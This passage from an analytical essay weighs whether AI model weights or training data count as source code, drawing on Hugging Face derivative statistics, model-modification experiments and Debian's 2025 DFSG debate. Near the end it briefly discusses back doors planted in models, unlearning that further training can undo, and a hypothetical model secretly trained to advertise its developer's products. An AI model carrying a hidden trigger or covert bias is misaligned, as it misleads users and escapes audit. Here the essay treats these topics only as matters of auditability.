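| Qwen (Alibaba) | 134,553 | 70% | 21% | 7% |
| Google | 74,703 | 52% | 43% | 4% |
| Meta | 38,818 | 34% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 44% | 32% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 28% | 42% | 23% |

Across all 20 organisations, adapters make up 53% of about 424,000 derivatives, fine-tunes 39% and quantised versions 6%. LoRA's true share is probably higher, because a model with a merged adapter looks like any other fine-tune. The total also includes image and robotics models, and image models in particular have many adapters that teach them an artistic style.

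The number of Qwen derivatives is growing quickly. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in March. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448 by the end of July, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Hugging Face报告*, put the figure above 170,000 on 1 December.

About 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, which was reporting on the same summer study. Because so many uploads get little use, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads. By that count, Qwen is still the model family that people fine-tune most.

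The pattern for downloads differs from that for uploads. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had trained annotators label 2,875 of the most popular models of all kinds, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, quantised models made up 12.2% of those downloads, models trained with LoRA or similar methods 8.8%, and merged models 1.3%. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for instance by quantising them, received over 22% of downloads of recent models. Many users therefore download a model that an intermediary has already changed.

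These counts all rely on imperfect labels. Hugging Face has no single flag for quantisation, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". The merge column in *hf derivatives monthly* is zero for every organisation, which can't be right, because Laufer and colleagues found merges. Outsiders also can't count the models that companies fine-tune and keep private, which may well be the most valuable.

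A more serious gap for the question of what counts as source is that the counts can't detect retraining. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the training data for most of its language models. *hf derivatives monthly* lists 1,529 adapters, 1,333 fine-tunes and 520 quantised versions of EleutherAI's models, so evidently many people worked from the weights even when they could have used the data. But someone who changed the data and trained again would produce a model with no parent weights, and would have little reason to label it a derivative. Such models are probably few because pretraining is expensive, but the labels can't confirm this.

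Modifying large models is also harder than one would expect from the memory figures. About a fifth of the fine-tuning discussions in *When Models Meet Users* came from people who needed help with the process itself, and the discussions were mostly about smaller models. Organisations with more resources modify very large models, though. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantisations or other adaptations of Chinese models.

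### Which weights a release contains

"The weights" can refer to several files. Basdevant and colleagues list base weights, intermediate checkpoints, weights adapted to a task, and compressed weights as separate components of a model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, shows how much it can matter which of these a developer publishes. OpenAI published two reasoning models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It released the finished assistants but no base models. It stored most of the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The larger model therefore takes a little over 60 gigabytes, compared with about 234 at 16 bits per weight, and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

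OpenAI post-trained the models with their weights already rounded to 4 bits and ran its published evaluations on these 4-bit versions. Training of this kind normally keeps a more precise copy of each weight to accumulate small updates, but OpenAI did not publish such a copy.

Users worked around the missing precision by converting the 4-bit values to 16 bits, as OpenAI's own fine-tuning guide does, and training a LoRA adapter on top. The conversion leaves each weight at its rounded value, but this is usually good enough for an adapter, for the same reason that QLoRA works. However, the merged model is nearly four times larger than the 4-bit original, and rounding it back to 4 bits can undo part of the training. Nvidia's engineers published a method that fine-tunes at 16 bits and then trains a little longer while simulating the rounding, so that the weights settle on values that still work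 at 4 bits.

The missing base model was a harder problem, because nobody can convert an assistant back into its earlier form. Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell, tried to approximate one for the smaller model by training a rank-16 adapter in three of its 24 layers on about 20,000 ordinary web documents, then merging it. The new model continued text much as a base model does and no longer behaved like an assistant, which suggests that a lot of the original ability had survived post-training. It is still a further-trained gpt-oss, and outsiders can't measure how far it is from the real base model, which OpenAI has kept private.

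## Changes that need the training data or training code

People have changed the tokenizer, the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the position encoding (how a model keeps track of word order) and the architecture of finished models, and several of them had no access to the original training data. Zhou argued in a 2025 proposal to Debian that the model file alone is not enough to make these changes.

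Each change needs some further training on text, but Zhou's argument depends on whether that text has to be the developer's own. Much of the evidence comes from developers who hold their own data, which can't settle the question, so experiments by outsiders are better evidence.

### A new tokenizer

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If someone changes the vocabulary, the new tokens have no embeddings, and the rest of the model was not trained on them. People change the vocabulary because most tokenizers handle English more efficiently than other languages. They split a Ukrainian sentence into more tokens than a comparable English one, so the model needs more computation to process it.

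In *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) added more than 80,000 tokens to Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 to cover Ukrainian better. They initialized each new embedding by averaging the embeddings of similar old tokens. Then they froze the rest of the model, ran the old and new versions on the same Ukrainian text, and adjusted the new embeddings to make the attention layers process each word as they had before.

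This took about 240 million tokens of text and seven hours of training. The model ran almost 50% faster on Ukrainian, but its average score fell from 78.2 to 77.3 on multiple-choice tests and from 12.7 to 11.8 on translation and summaries. With the first guess alone, the two scores would have been 43.0 and 2.1.

Smaller models lost more. Across Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili, the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 fell from 10.8 to 6.1 on translation and summaries, and the Qwen 3 model of the same size fell from 13.4 to 8.9. The method also copies the old model's behaviour, so it can't add a language that the old model can't handle. Adding a new language takes a lot of text in that language, but Fujii and colleagues showed with Japanese that the text doesn't have to be the developer's own.

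Replacing the whole tokenizer is harder than extending it. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites earlier findings that replacement takes extensive continued pretraining to avoid a loss of quality. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) describes a shortcut that needs no training and builds each new embedding from a few existing ones. The open-source package mergekit now includes this method.

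*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) replaced the tokenizer of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 with that of a Qwen model. The researchers used LoRA and roughly 0.6 billion tokens from a public dataset to train the modified model to assign each stretch of text the same probability as the original model. Its average score on seven tests fell from 59.3 to 58.6. When they made the model read raw bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead of tokens, the best result was 53.5.

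Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, moved to bytes more thoroughly, starting from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. They kept the large middle part of the model and added small new networks that group bytes into patches at the input and turn patches back into bytes at the output. They first trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens, and then the whole model on 39.3 billion, which is less than 1% of the tokens typically used in pretraining.

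The new model scored 75.1 on tests of spelling and characters, against 56.0 for Olmo 3. It scored slightly higher on code (40.7 against 39.5) and lower on mathematics (48.9 against 55.3). Most of the other losses were a point or two.

The experiment shows how little compute it takes to start from the weights, but the training text came from Ai2's own pretraining mix, so it is weaker evidence of what someone with only the weights could do. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained the unmodified Olmo 3 further on the same text, and concluded that most of the remaining gap came from the continued training and not from the switch to bytes.

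They transferred post-training to the new model with little extra computation, using the arithmetic of model merging. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of an Olmo 3 model that Ai2 had trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to the matching layers of the new model. The new model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about level with the Olmo 3 model's 66.9%.

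### Longer context and position encoding

When a language model processes a token, its attention layers compare that token with each earlier one. Most current models mark word order with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. RoPE splits the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair d of a token at position m turns by m·θ_d, where

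θ_d = 10,000^(−2d/D)

and D is how many numbers there are. The comparison between two tokens then depends only on how far apart they are. The first pairs turn quickly and record the order of nearby words. The last ones turn so slowly that they may not complete a single rotation in the longest text the model trained on. A longer text pushes them to angles the model has never seen, and its performance collapses.

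Meta trained Llama 2 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Extending that to 131,072 tokens means increasing the length by a factor of s = 32. The obvious method is to divide every rotation frequency θ by s, which keeps the new positions within the old range of angles. But this makes the order of nearby words harder to distinguish, and beyond a factor of about 8 the output degrades even after fine-tuning.

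Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treated each pair according to how many full turns it makes in the original 4,096 tokens:

- pairs that make less than one turn have their θ divided by s;
- pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their θ;
- pairs in between get a blend of the two.

Peng and colleagues also multiplied the attention scores by a constant, about 1.8 for s = 32. These edits can be made without training, but the model needs some training on long texts to use them well. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 for 600 steps on a collection of old books, using about 2.5 billion tokens, equivalent in size to roughly 0.1% of the original pretraining data.

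The 2024 survey *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* reports that the resulting models found a planted passkey more than 99% of the time at every length up to 128,000 tokens and lost little performance on ordinary tests. So outsiders had lengthened the context window two years before Zhou's proposal, without Meta's data and for very little money.

Finding a passkey is an easy test, though. *Think Twice* (2026) gives a fuller account of what extending the context length achieves. The developers of Metis-1.6 trained a model at 4,096 tokens, then extended it with 18 billion tokens of long documents. Its success rate in finding a planted fact in 131,072 tokens rose from 19.5% to 66.9%, while its average on seven short tests fell only from 62.7 to 62.2. On a broader set of long-text tasks, it scored 84.5% at 4,000 tokens but only 60.1% at 128,000.

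Outside researchers can work at a similar scale. *PolicyLong* (2026) extended the context length of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 with 4 billion tokens of training. Skipping this training works less well. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with YaRN's edits and no training on long texts stays fluent but behaves much as if the earlier part of the text were missing.

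Gelberg and colleagues' remedy was to delete the position encoding, the third item on Zhou's list. A model can work without one because each token sees only the tokens before it, which gives some information about order. Training without a position encoding from the start produces a worse model, so they removed RoPE only after the model had trained with it, then trained a little more at the original text length. A small model called SmolLM recovered over 95% of its performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens of this extra training, or 0.8% of the number used in its original training.

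They did the same to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, using 20 billion tokens. The modified model averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 20.0 for the original and 19.1 with YaRN's edits alone. Meta has not released Llama 2's training data, so they must have used other text.

The main risk of these changes is forgetting. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a model of medical records that stopped marking the ends of hospital visits after its developers applied YaRN, which had worked on their smaller models. They went back to the original RoPE settings. Developers who have the original data can reduce the risk by mixing it into the new training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the extension of Apertus, an open model, took four steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each, and that most of those tokens came from a mixture the model had already trained on.

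Open data published for one model can also help developers modify another that never trained on it. The developers of Instella-MoE extended their model's context window from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on a 100-billion-token mix that Ai2 had published for Olmo 3. The mix includes general text meant to limit forgetting, but according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), skills in mathematics, code and reasoning could still decline, so the developers added a shorter second training stage to recover them.

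Some limits come from pretraining, and training on more text afterward may not remove them. For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), researchers pretrained models on 140 billion tokens each, using the same data in the same order but slightly different architectures. They then extended all the models to longer texts in the same way, with 10 billion tokens of Ai2's long documents. The models' scores before the extension largely did not predict their scores after it. A user could choose an open-weight model for its good results on short texts, find that it extends badly, and have no remedy except pretraining a different one.

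### A new architecture

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so developers look for kinds that need less. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, designed one in which each token attends to only a selected few earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the company introduced it by continuing to train its model V3.1-Terminus, and changed nothing else in the architecture.

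Zhipu used the same method for GLM-5. It continued training its own base model for 20 billion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports that this was enough to match the original model. The old and new versions performed equally well after the team fine-tuned them on the same data. Other researchers have converted models to a different form of attention that also needs less compute, and the conversion usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025).

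DeepSeek and Zhipu had their own training data and code and could have started again, but they started from the weights because it was much cheaper. Zhipu also reused the data and settings from the last stage of pretraining, and neither case shows how well an outsider with different text would have done. I would expect a modest loss, based on the tokenizer and context experiments, but those used much smaller models.

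These conversions work because they keep most of the weight matrices. Changing the model's width would alter the shape of nearly every matrix and leave little to keep. The usual option then is distillation, training a new model to imitate the old one's output. One experiment in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* distilled an 8-billion-weight mathematics model into a 2-billion-weight Gemma. The small model averaged 53.3% on two mathematics tests, against 74.6% for its teacher. Ordinary training on the same questions and answers, with no teacher, reached 51.7%, so most of the small model's score came from the data. That dataset was public, and the teacher had trained on it.

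### Removing what a model has learned

Zhou points out that a developer who discovers a pirated book in the training data can easily delete it from the dataset, but can't easily remove its influence from billions of weights. People with only the weights can try unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress some knowledge, while people with the data can filter it and train again.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared the two on biology knowledge that could help someone do harm. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, with the same architecture but different data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of more selectively chosen material.

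The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The strict version removed all of these. A milder version, used on the selective material, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could let them back in. Scanning everything took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training did.

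For unlearning, they chose circuit breaking, one of the strongest known methods. It trains LoRA adapters to scramble the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic while leaving its activity on other text unchanged.

Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Both lowered scores on the unwanted topic with little effect on general ability. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on questions where the model could not see the choices.

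Then O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the topic. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps, whereas earlier unlearning defences had failed within several hundred. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when they fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models didn't change. So the insurance company from the last section could suppress a topic in its model, train the model on its claims letters, and find that the topic had come back.

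Filtering didn't stop a model from answering questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and no defence survived fine-tuning combined with such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on deliberately false documents about the topic, which didn't improve on filtering. Their models were well below the standard of good commercial models of that size. The filter also relied on the topic having a recognisable vocabulary. I doubt it would work as well on a habit spread thinly over the whole corpus, such as flattering the reader.

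Distilling a model on filtered text may be a middle way, because the new model never sees the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues mention a proof of concept by another team, but that team used models with at most 500 million weights and tested them against only 500 steps of fine-tuning. For now, the best evidence for durable removal comes from filtering before pretraining, which the holder of the weights can't do.

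### Finding out why a model behaves as it does

Researchers who have a model's weights can rerun the same version years later, see the probability it assigns to every token, and examine its layers. Michaelov and colleagues judge open weights sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, but only sometimes sufficient for explaining a model's inner workings, because the explanation may lie in the training data or code.

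If Olmo 3 gives the wrong date for a treaty, a reader can search its published training corpus for that date. Ai2 also runs OlmoTrace, a tool that finds training passages that match a response word for word. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the error there, but it identifies a possible source. GLM-5.2 has no published corpus to search, so the reader can only prompt the model for the source of the date, and its answer will be generated text, not a record of its training data.

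To establish causes, researchers need to change the training data and see what happens. The Open Source Initiative cites a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. They used checkpoints and the full dataset, since a model forgets a fact while it trains on other text, and unfamiliar text might have changed how fast it forgot. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models for similar research. A difference between two of those models probably comes from the documents that were filtered out.

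Zhou also worries that somebody might plant a back door, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou planned to plant one in a toy network on a Raspberry Pi and wanted to know how people would fix it by modifying the matrices. Presumably they would fine-tune the model rather than edit numbers by hand. That could work if they knew the trigger, but otherwise they wouldn't know what to train against, and the circuit-breaking results suggest that further training can hide a behaviour without removing it.

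Having the data would help, but only to a limited extent. A person would need more than 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens without a break. Judging by O'Brien and colleagues' filter, software can scan that much text in weeks, but someone has to specify what to look for. A dishonest developer could also publish a clean corpus and train on a different one. The only real check would be to train the model again on the published corpus and compare the results.

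Zhou points out that without the data nobody can study whether a model learned from GPL code or repeats it without credit. A tester with only the weights could prompt the model with the opening of a well-known GPL file. If the model continued it word for word for several pages, the file was almost certainly in the data, but if it didn't, the tester still wouldn't know. Someone with Olmo 3's corpus can search its code directly, but would still have to work out each file's licence, and many web pages don't state one.

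### The price of training again

The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The table uses this rule to scale down the $2.75 million cost of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model. The figures are rough and leave out failed runs and staff. The sizes of the models in *Cracks in the Foundation* are estimated from the usual guideline of 20 tokens per weight.

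| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | $2,750,000 |
| One model in *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $59,000 |
| One model in *Cracks in the Foundation* | about 7 billion | 140 billion | $15,000 |
| One of Gelberg and colleagues' models trained from scratch | 0.5 billion | 16 billion | $125 |

Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at Ai2's price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining the same model again would cost more than 800 times as much. The gap widens for larger models because they are pretrained on more tokens, while a company fine-tuning on its claims letters has the same number of letters whatever the model's size.

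A university group could afford the last two rows, and a student could afford the last one, which is the practical argument for small models with open data, such as Ai2's Olmicro family. Its checkpoints make experiments cheaper because researchers pay only for the part of training they want to change. But results from small models may not hold for large ones. YaRN worked on the smaller medical models but damaged the 4-billion-weight one, and Minixhofer and colleagues found that their 1-billion-weight model depended more on careful staging than their 7-billion-weight model.

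Even a group that can afford to retrain a model won't get the same model back. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A thousand GPUs may add their results in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny differences grow over hundreds of thousands of updates. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this requires matching hardware and software and usually slows training.

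Zhou defines a reproduction as a model with "very similar or identical" performance and behaviour. This seems achievable with the original data and code. In Zhou's view, gathering substitute data and writing new training software from a developer's description only mimics the work.

Still, because retraining produces inexact copies, training data is less useful than source code in two ways. First, small differences between a published model and a retrained one could come from rounding or from documents the developer hid, so retraining is a weak test of the developer's honesty. Second, someone who retrains a model to remove one book gets a new model with its own quirks and would have to test everything again. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even adding more text from similar sources can change a model's abilities abruptly.

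The last table lists the changes in this section by what people needed to make them. "Other text" means suitable text from any source.

| Kind of change | Artefacts needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer for a language the model knows | Weights and other text | Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl adapted Gemma 3 to Ukrainian in seven hours and lost about one point on each average |
| Language the model barely knows | Weights and a large amount of text in that language | Fujii and colleagues used up to 100 billion tokens of Japanese |
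| Bytes instead of tokens | Weights and other text; better results with more text and new layers | Llama 3.2 lost about six points with 0.6 billion tokens; Minixhofer and colleagues came closer with 39.3 billion from Olmo 3's own data |
| Longer context window | Weights and long documents | Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens in 600 steps |
| Position encoding | Weights and other text | Gelberg and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 with 20 billion tokens |
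| Cheaper attention | Weights and general text; untested at this scale without the developer's data | Zhipu used 20 billion tokens and DeepSeek 943.7 billion |
| Different width | Other text, plus the old weights as a teacher | Distillation gave a small Gemma 53.3% in mathematics, against 51.7% without a teacher |
| Suppressing a topic | Weights | Circuit breaking worked until somebody fine-tuned the model |
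| Removing a topic durably | Training data, training code and a full training run | O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |
| Tracing outputs and checking licences | Training data | Ai2's published corpus allows direct searches |
| Testing what caused a behaviour | Training data, training code and often checkpoints | Researchers added new information to Olmo's data and tracked what it forgot |

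## Weights or data: the argument over what the source of a model is

Outsiders who have only a model's weights can change a great deal about it, but they can't durably remove something it has learned or trace an answer back to the text behind it. People disagree about whether weights still count as source given these limits. Debian's developers debated the question at length in spring 2025 as they prepared to vote on it.

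The vote would have decided where Debian could put a model. Debian's main archive holds the operating system, and everything there must meet the DFSG. The non-free section holds files that Debian may legally distribute but that fail the guidelines, and contrib holds free programs that depend on something non-free. If weights count as source, an openly licensed model can go into main. Otherwise it goes into non-free at best, and a program that can't work without it goes into contrib.

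### The 2025 resolution

Mo Zhou had objected for years to openly licensed models with hidden training data, and was still calling them "ToxicCandy" in a 2024 exchange. On 19 April 2025 Zhou proposed a general resolution, a vote open to all of Debian's roughly one thousand developers.

Zhou's *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) called for keeping a model out of main, even under a free licence, if its developer had withheld either the training data or the training program. It left open whether non-free could accept such models and did not address the software that runs them. It applied to image and speech models as well as language models.

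A Debian resolution needs five sponsors before discussion can start. The official record, *General Resolution* (2025), lists eight sponsors for Zhou's text and gives 21 April as the start of discussion.

Simon McVittie asked how many packages in main already contained models of this kind, and whether Debian would have to remove them in the middle of preparing its next release. Nobody had counted, but one likely case was GNU Backgammon (gnubg), which has been in Debian since 2001 and plays with a small neural network. Stefano Zacchiroli had found that its training program was apparently available under the GPL and its training data apparently without any licence. Russ Allbery, who once maintained the package, thought that records of backgammon games were probably not copyrightable anyway. Zhou conceded in an appendix that almost no useful existing model could enter main under the proposal.

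Other developers drafted alternatives. The strictest, Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025), required every work used in training to be available, open to audit and under a free licence. It also required the training software to be in main. If a model was not trained while Debian built the package, retraining it had to produce an effectively identical model. Even Olmo 3 would fail, because most of its corpus consists of web pages whose authors never granted a free licence. Sam Hartman and Aigars Mahinovs wrote more permissive alternatives in early May.

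Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May, writing that the community was "underprepared" and that people with other views had too little time to write their own options. Zhou also wanted to scan the whole archive for files that might contain models, and expected the remaining work to take a couple of months. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew the same day, noting that the option had too few seconds. Mahinovs withdrew too, hoping for more research and clearer court rulings before another attempt. Branden Robinson quoted to the list the constitutional rule that a resolution lapses once nobody stands behind any option. Allbery thought Zhou had made the right decision, because the developers had discovered that they hadn't thought the question through.

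Debian has not voted on the question since. Pappacoda (2025), who had seconded Zhou's proposal, still presented it as open in a November talk, *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)*. Since the start of 2026, a separate team has checked new packages against the DFSG. Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue* commits that team to taking grey areas to the wider community instead of inventing requirements.

Glaser resubmitted the counter-proposal in February 2026, during a different debate, about whether contributors may use AI tools. One clause would make anything produced with a model at most as free as the model itself. Someone on the list objected that this would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and LLVM, presumably because those projects contain AI-assisted code.

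That second debate did reach a vote in August 2026, when developers chose among eight texts. The winning text beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), it neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and it makes contributors responsible for what they submit. It leaves existing policies on software freedom in force and does not mention models in main, so Zhou's question still has no official answer.

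### The case for weights

Mahinovs argues that when a company needs a model for its own field, specialists take one that already has broad knowledge and a good command of the language and train it further on the company's documents. For that purpose, the finished model is the form people prefer to modify. Mahinovs accepts that recreating a language model requires the original data, but holds that modifying one does not.

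If source means whatever form people modify in practice, then the weights are the source, though most fine-tuners did not have the original training data to start from. The derivatives of EleutherAI's models suggest that many would choose the weights even if they had the data. Hartman, drawing on a year's work with language models, also doubts that people with the data would start from it.

Allbery replies that how often people do something doesn't settle what counts as source. Almost every program on a Debian system uses libc, the standard C library, and hardly anyone needs to change it. Debian still wouldn't ship libc without its source, because someone occasionally does. This is a good reply if source must allow every kind of change. It also shows a weakness in defining source by what modifiers usually do, since the case for requiring source would then be weakest for the most widely used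 and least modified software.

Mahinovs also applied the Desert Island test, a thought experiment about whether a castaway with no network connection could use the freedoms a licence grants. The castaway can't download the vast amount of data needed to retrain a model, but can fine-tune the copy on their laptop. Allbery pointed out that a castaway is better off with almost any program, even a proprietary one, than with none, so the example can't show that a model is free.

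Another of Mahinovs's examples is a programming editor that saves its settings as a binary dump of its memory. An experienced maintainer uses the menus to set up excellent defaults, then ships the dump. The dump is surely the source, even though the experience that shaped it stays in the maintainer's head. Mahinovs compares that experience to training data.

Allbery agrees about the dump, but says this is because a person made it directly, using the editor as a tool. A program computes a model's weights from files. The difference matters because the developer can copy those files, change them and run the program again to get a different model, but nobody can do that with a maintainer's experience. In this respect, training data is closer to a grammar file than to the cat in Poli's photograph.

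After the withdrawal, Mahinovs asked whether the training data is still the preferred form for making modifications if any use of it takes 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month and a few billion dollars. For almost everyone outside the largest companies, it isn't. But the developer that spent the money did use the data, and may well do so again for its next model, so the cost alone doesn't show that it prefers the weights.

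The figure is also extreme. Ai2 needed only about a thousand chips for Olmo 3, and in the talk Pappacoda mentions a project that trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in 20 minutes. If cost determined what counts as the source, training data would be the source of a small model but not of a larger one made the same way. The answer would also change as chips became cheaper.

### The compiler analogy

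Zhou justifies the proposal by comparing training to compiling. A programmer writes emacs.c, and the compiler gcc turns it into the binary of the text editor Emacs. The file is the source because it is the input. In training, the data is the input, the training software processes it, and the model is the output. Zhou concludes that the data and the training software together are the source, and that the weights correspond to the binary.

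Both processes are automatic, turn something people can read into something they can't, and let the original developer keep the readable part private. The analogy also explains a practical worry about security. Debian fixes a program by changing its source, and other developers can read the change. A fix to a model's weights would be a long list of altered numbers or a new file, and Zhou argues that only the original developer could understand it.

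Nobody counts gcc as part of the source of Emacs, so Zhou's version already departs from how compilers are usually treated. The Open Source Initiative's distinction between standardised compilers and training code would justify that departure.

A more serious difference is that parts of a program's source code correspond to separate parts of the binary. If a programmer deletes the spelling checker from an editor's source and recompiles, the rest of the editor works as before. A training document slightly changes nearly all of a model's weights, so retraining without it gives a model that is slightly different everywhere. Editing the data is thus a less precise way to make a small change than editing source code, although it is still the best method known for removing a whole topic.

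Weights can also be a starting point for further development. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a comment thread on the Linux news site LWN, mb (2025) compared using a finished model to settling for a closed binary. Another reader, kleptog, answered that a binary is good only for running, while a model's weights contain everything there is about the model. Developers' habits support kleptog's distinction. They don't compile the next version of Emacs from the old binary, but DeepSeek made V3.2 by training its previous model further.

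Hartman thinks Smalltalk is a better comparison. Smalltalk programmers traditionally change a system while it runs and save its whole state as a new file. To Hartman, full fine-tuning looks much like that, and a LoRA adapter looks like the patch files that point 4 of the DFSG allows. The comparison fits the way people work on models, but it fits less well when they want to know what they are changing, since a Smalltalk programmer can usually read the code of the part in question and a fine-tuner can't read the weights.

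Allbery was sympathetic to the compiler analogy and in April called it the simplest and most consistent position Debian could take, but listed several practical problems with it. While maintaining gnubg, Allbery often patched the program's ordinary code but never considered editing the training data and "recompiling". Debian couldn't be sure it had a model's real source unless it trained the model itself, which might cost more than it would want to spend and would probably not return the same weights in any case. Allbery also suspected that some developers throw their data away because they would start over if they wanted a new model.

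Storage is another obstacle. Pappacoda compares GPT-2's 40-gigabyte dataset with Debian's largest package, which is 1 gigabyte. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 500 times the size of GPT-2's dataset. Smaller collections such as TinyStories, at about 2 gigabytes, would be manageable, and Pappacoda points out that many useful models aren't language models at all.

The analogy between training data and source code is strongest if source has to allow every kind of change, since some changes need the data. It is a much weaker description of what most people who modify models do. It fits the original developer's work when they pretrain a new model, because they work on the data, but it fits less well when they update an existing model, because they often work on the weights.

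### Source that people can audit

Allbery's fullest statement came after the withdrawal. Its argument is that source must be auditable and that weights are not, even when they are good enough for the changes a particular user wants. This argument does not depend on the compiler analogy.

Allbery's main example is a model trained to advertise its developer's products. Free software has always let authors put advertising into a program, on the understanding that everyone else may remove it. Somebody with the training data could look for the documents responsible and, at least for a small model, retrain without them, but somebody with only the weights would first have to work out from the model's behaviour that it was biased.

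The example is a persuasive argument for having the data, but much weaker evidence of which form developers prefer to modify. Of the four readings of the test, only the audit reading clearly supports Allbery. Someone who reads the test in terms of upstream's practice could accept everything Allbery says about hidden advertising and still classify the weights as source. Debian could still adopt Allbery's wider definition, since the DFSG doesn't define source.

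If the developer never kept the training data, the weights pass a test based on upstream's practice but still fail Allbery's. Not all supporters of the data side agree with Allbery. In *Back to basics*, an LWN discussion that followed the withdrawal, pabs (2025) argues that free software should give the author and later recipients roughly equal access to a work. On that view, an author who secretly keeps a better copy fails. If the author deleted the better copy just to put others at the same disadvantage, the case is debatable. If the author deleted it for some other reason, the answer depends on the circumstances.

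In the same discussion, a reader called interalia defended treating weights as source, arguing that the GPL's wording is meant to stop people from publishing scrambled code and calling it source, which companies that withhold training data usually aren't trying to do. pabs answered that companies mostly withhold data either because they have no right to redistribute it or because they want to hinder competitors. But the Free Software Foundation's test concerns the form the developer uses to make changes, and the recipient lacks that form whatever the developer's reason for withholding it.

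Allbery would also exclude some models whose training was lawful. For example, an image classifier that recognises cats may be a fair use of the photographs it was trained on. But if the photographers haven't agreed to free licensing, Debian can't redistribute the labelled photographs as free software, so in Allbery's view the classifier has no free source.

### Hartman's intermediate text

Hartman posted *Proposal Alternative* (2025), subtitled "A Model Can Be a Preferred form of Modification", on 5 May. It would have admitted a model to main if Debian could give users a practical way to modify it. Hartman gave three examples of what might be enough:

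- the original training data;
- a base model, together with the data for any fine-tuning done on top of it;
- the model and the tools for further fine-tuning, provided that upstream really does modify the model that way.

Under the last sentence of the text, however, nothing can be the preferred form if upstream has "a more preferred form of modification that is not public". So a company can't train from data in private, offer fine-tuning scripts to everyone else, and claim to have released the preferred form.

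This matches upstream's practice almost exactly. Hartman had defended the same reading that February against Sam Johnston, who wanted Debian to require the data because some people modifying a model will always want to use it. Hartman answered that Debian looks at what the people working on a project and its package do when they change it.

Hartman's strongest example is a spam filter. *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) describes training the filter rspamd on unwanted and wanted messages. Each round of training adjusts the existing model without going back to the first batch of mail, and Hartman doesn't keep all of that mail. The filter's user is both its upstream and its modifier, so the model is the source under either of those readings. The model would still not count as source if source had to allow every kind of change, because changing how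 the filter splits mail into words would require the old messages.
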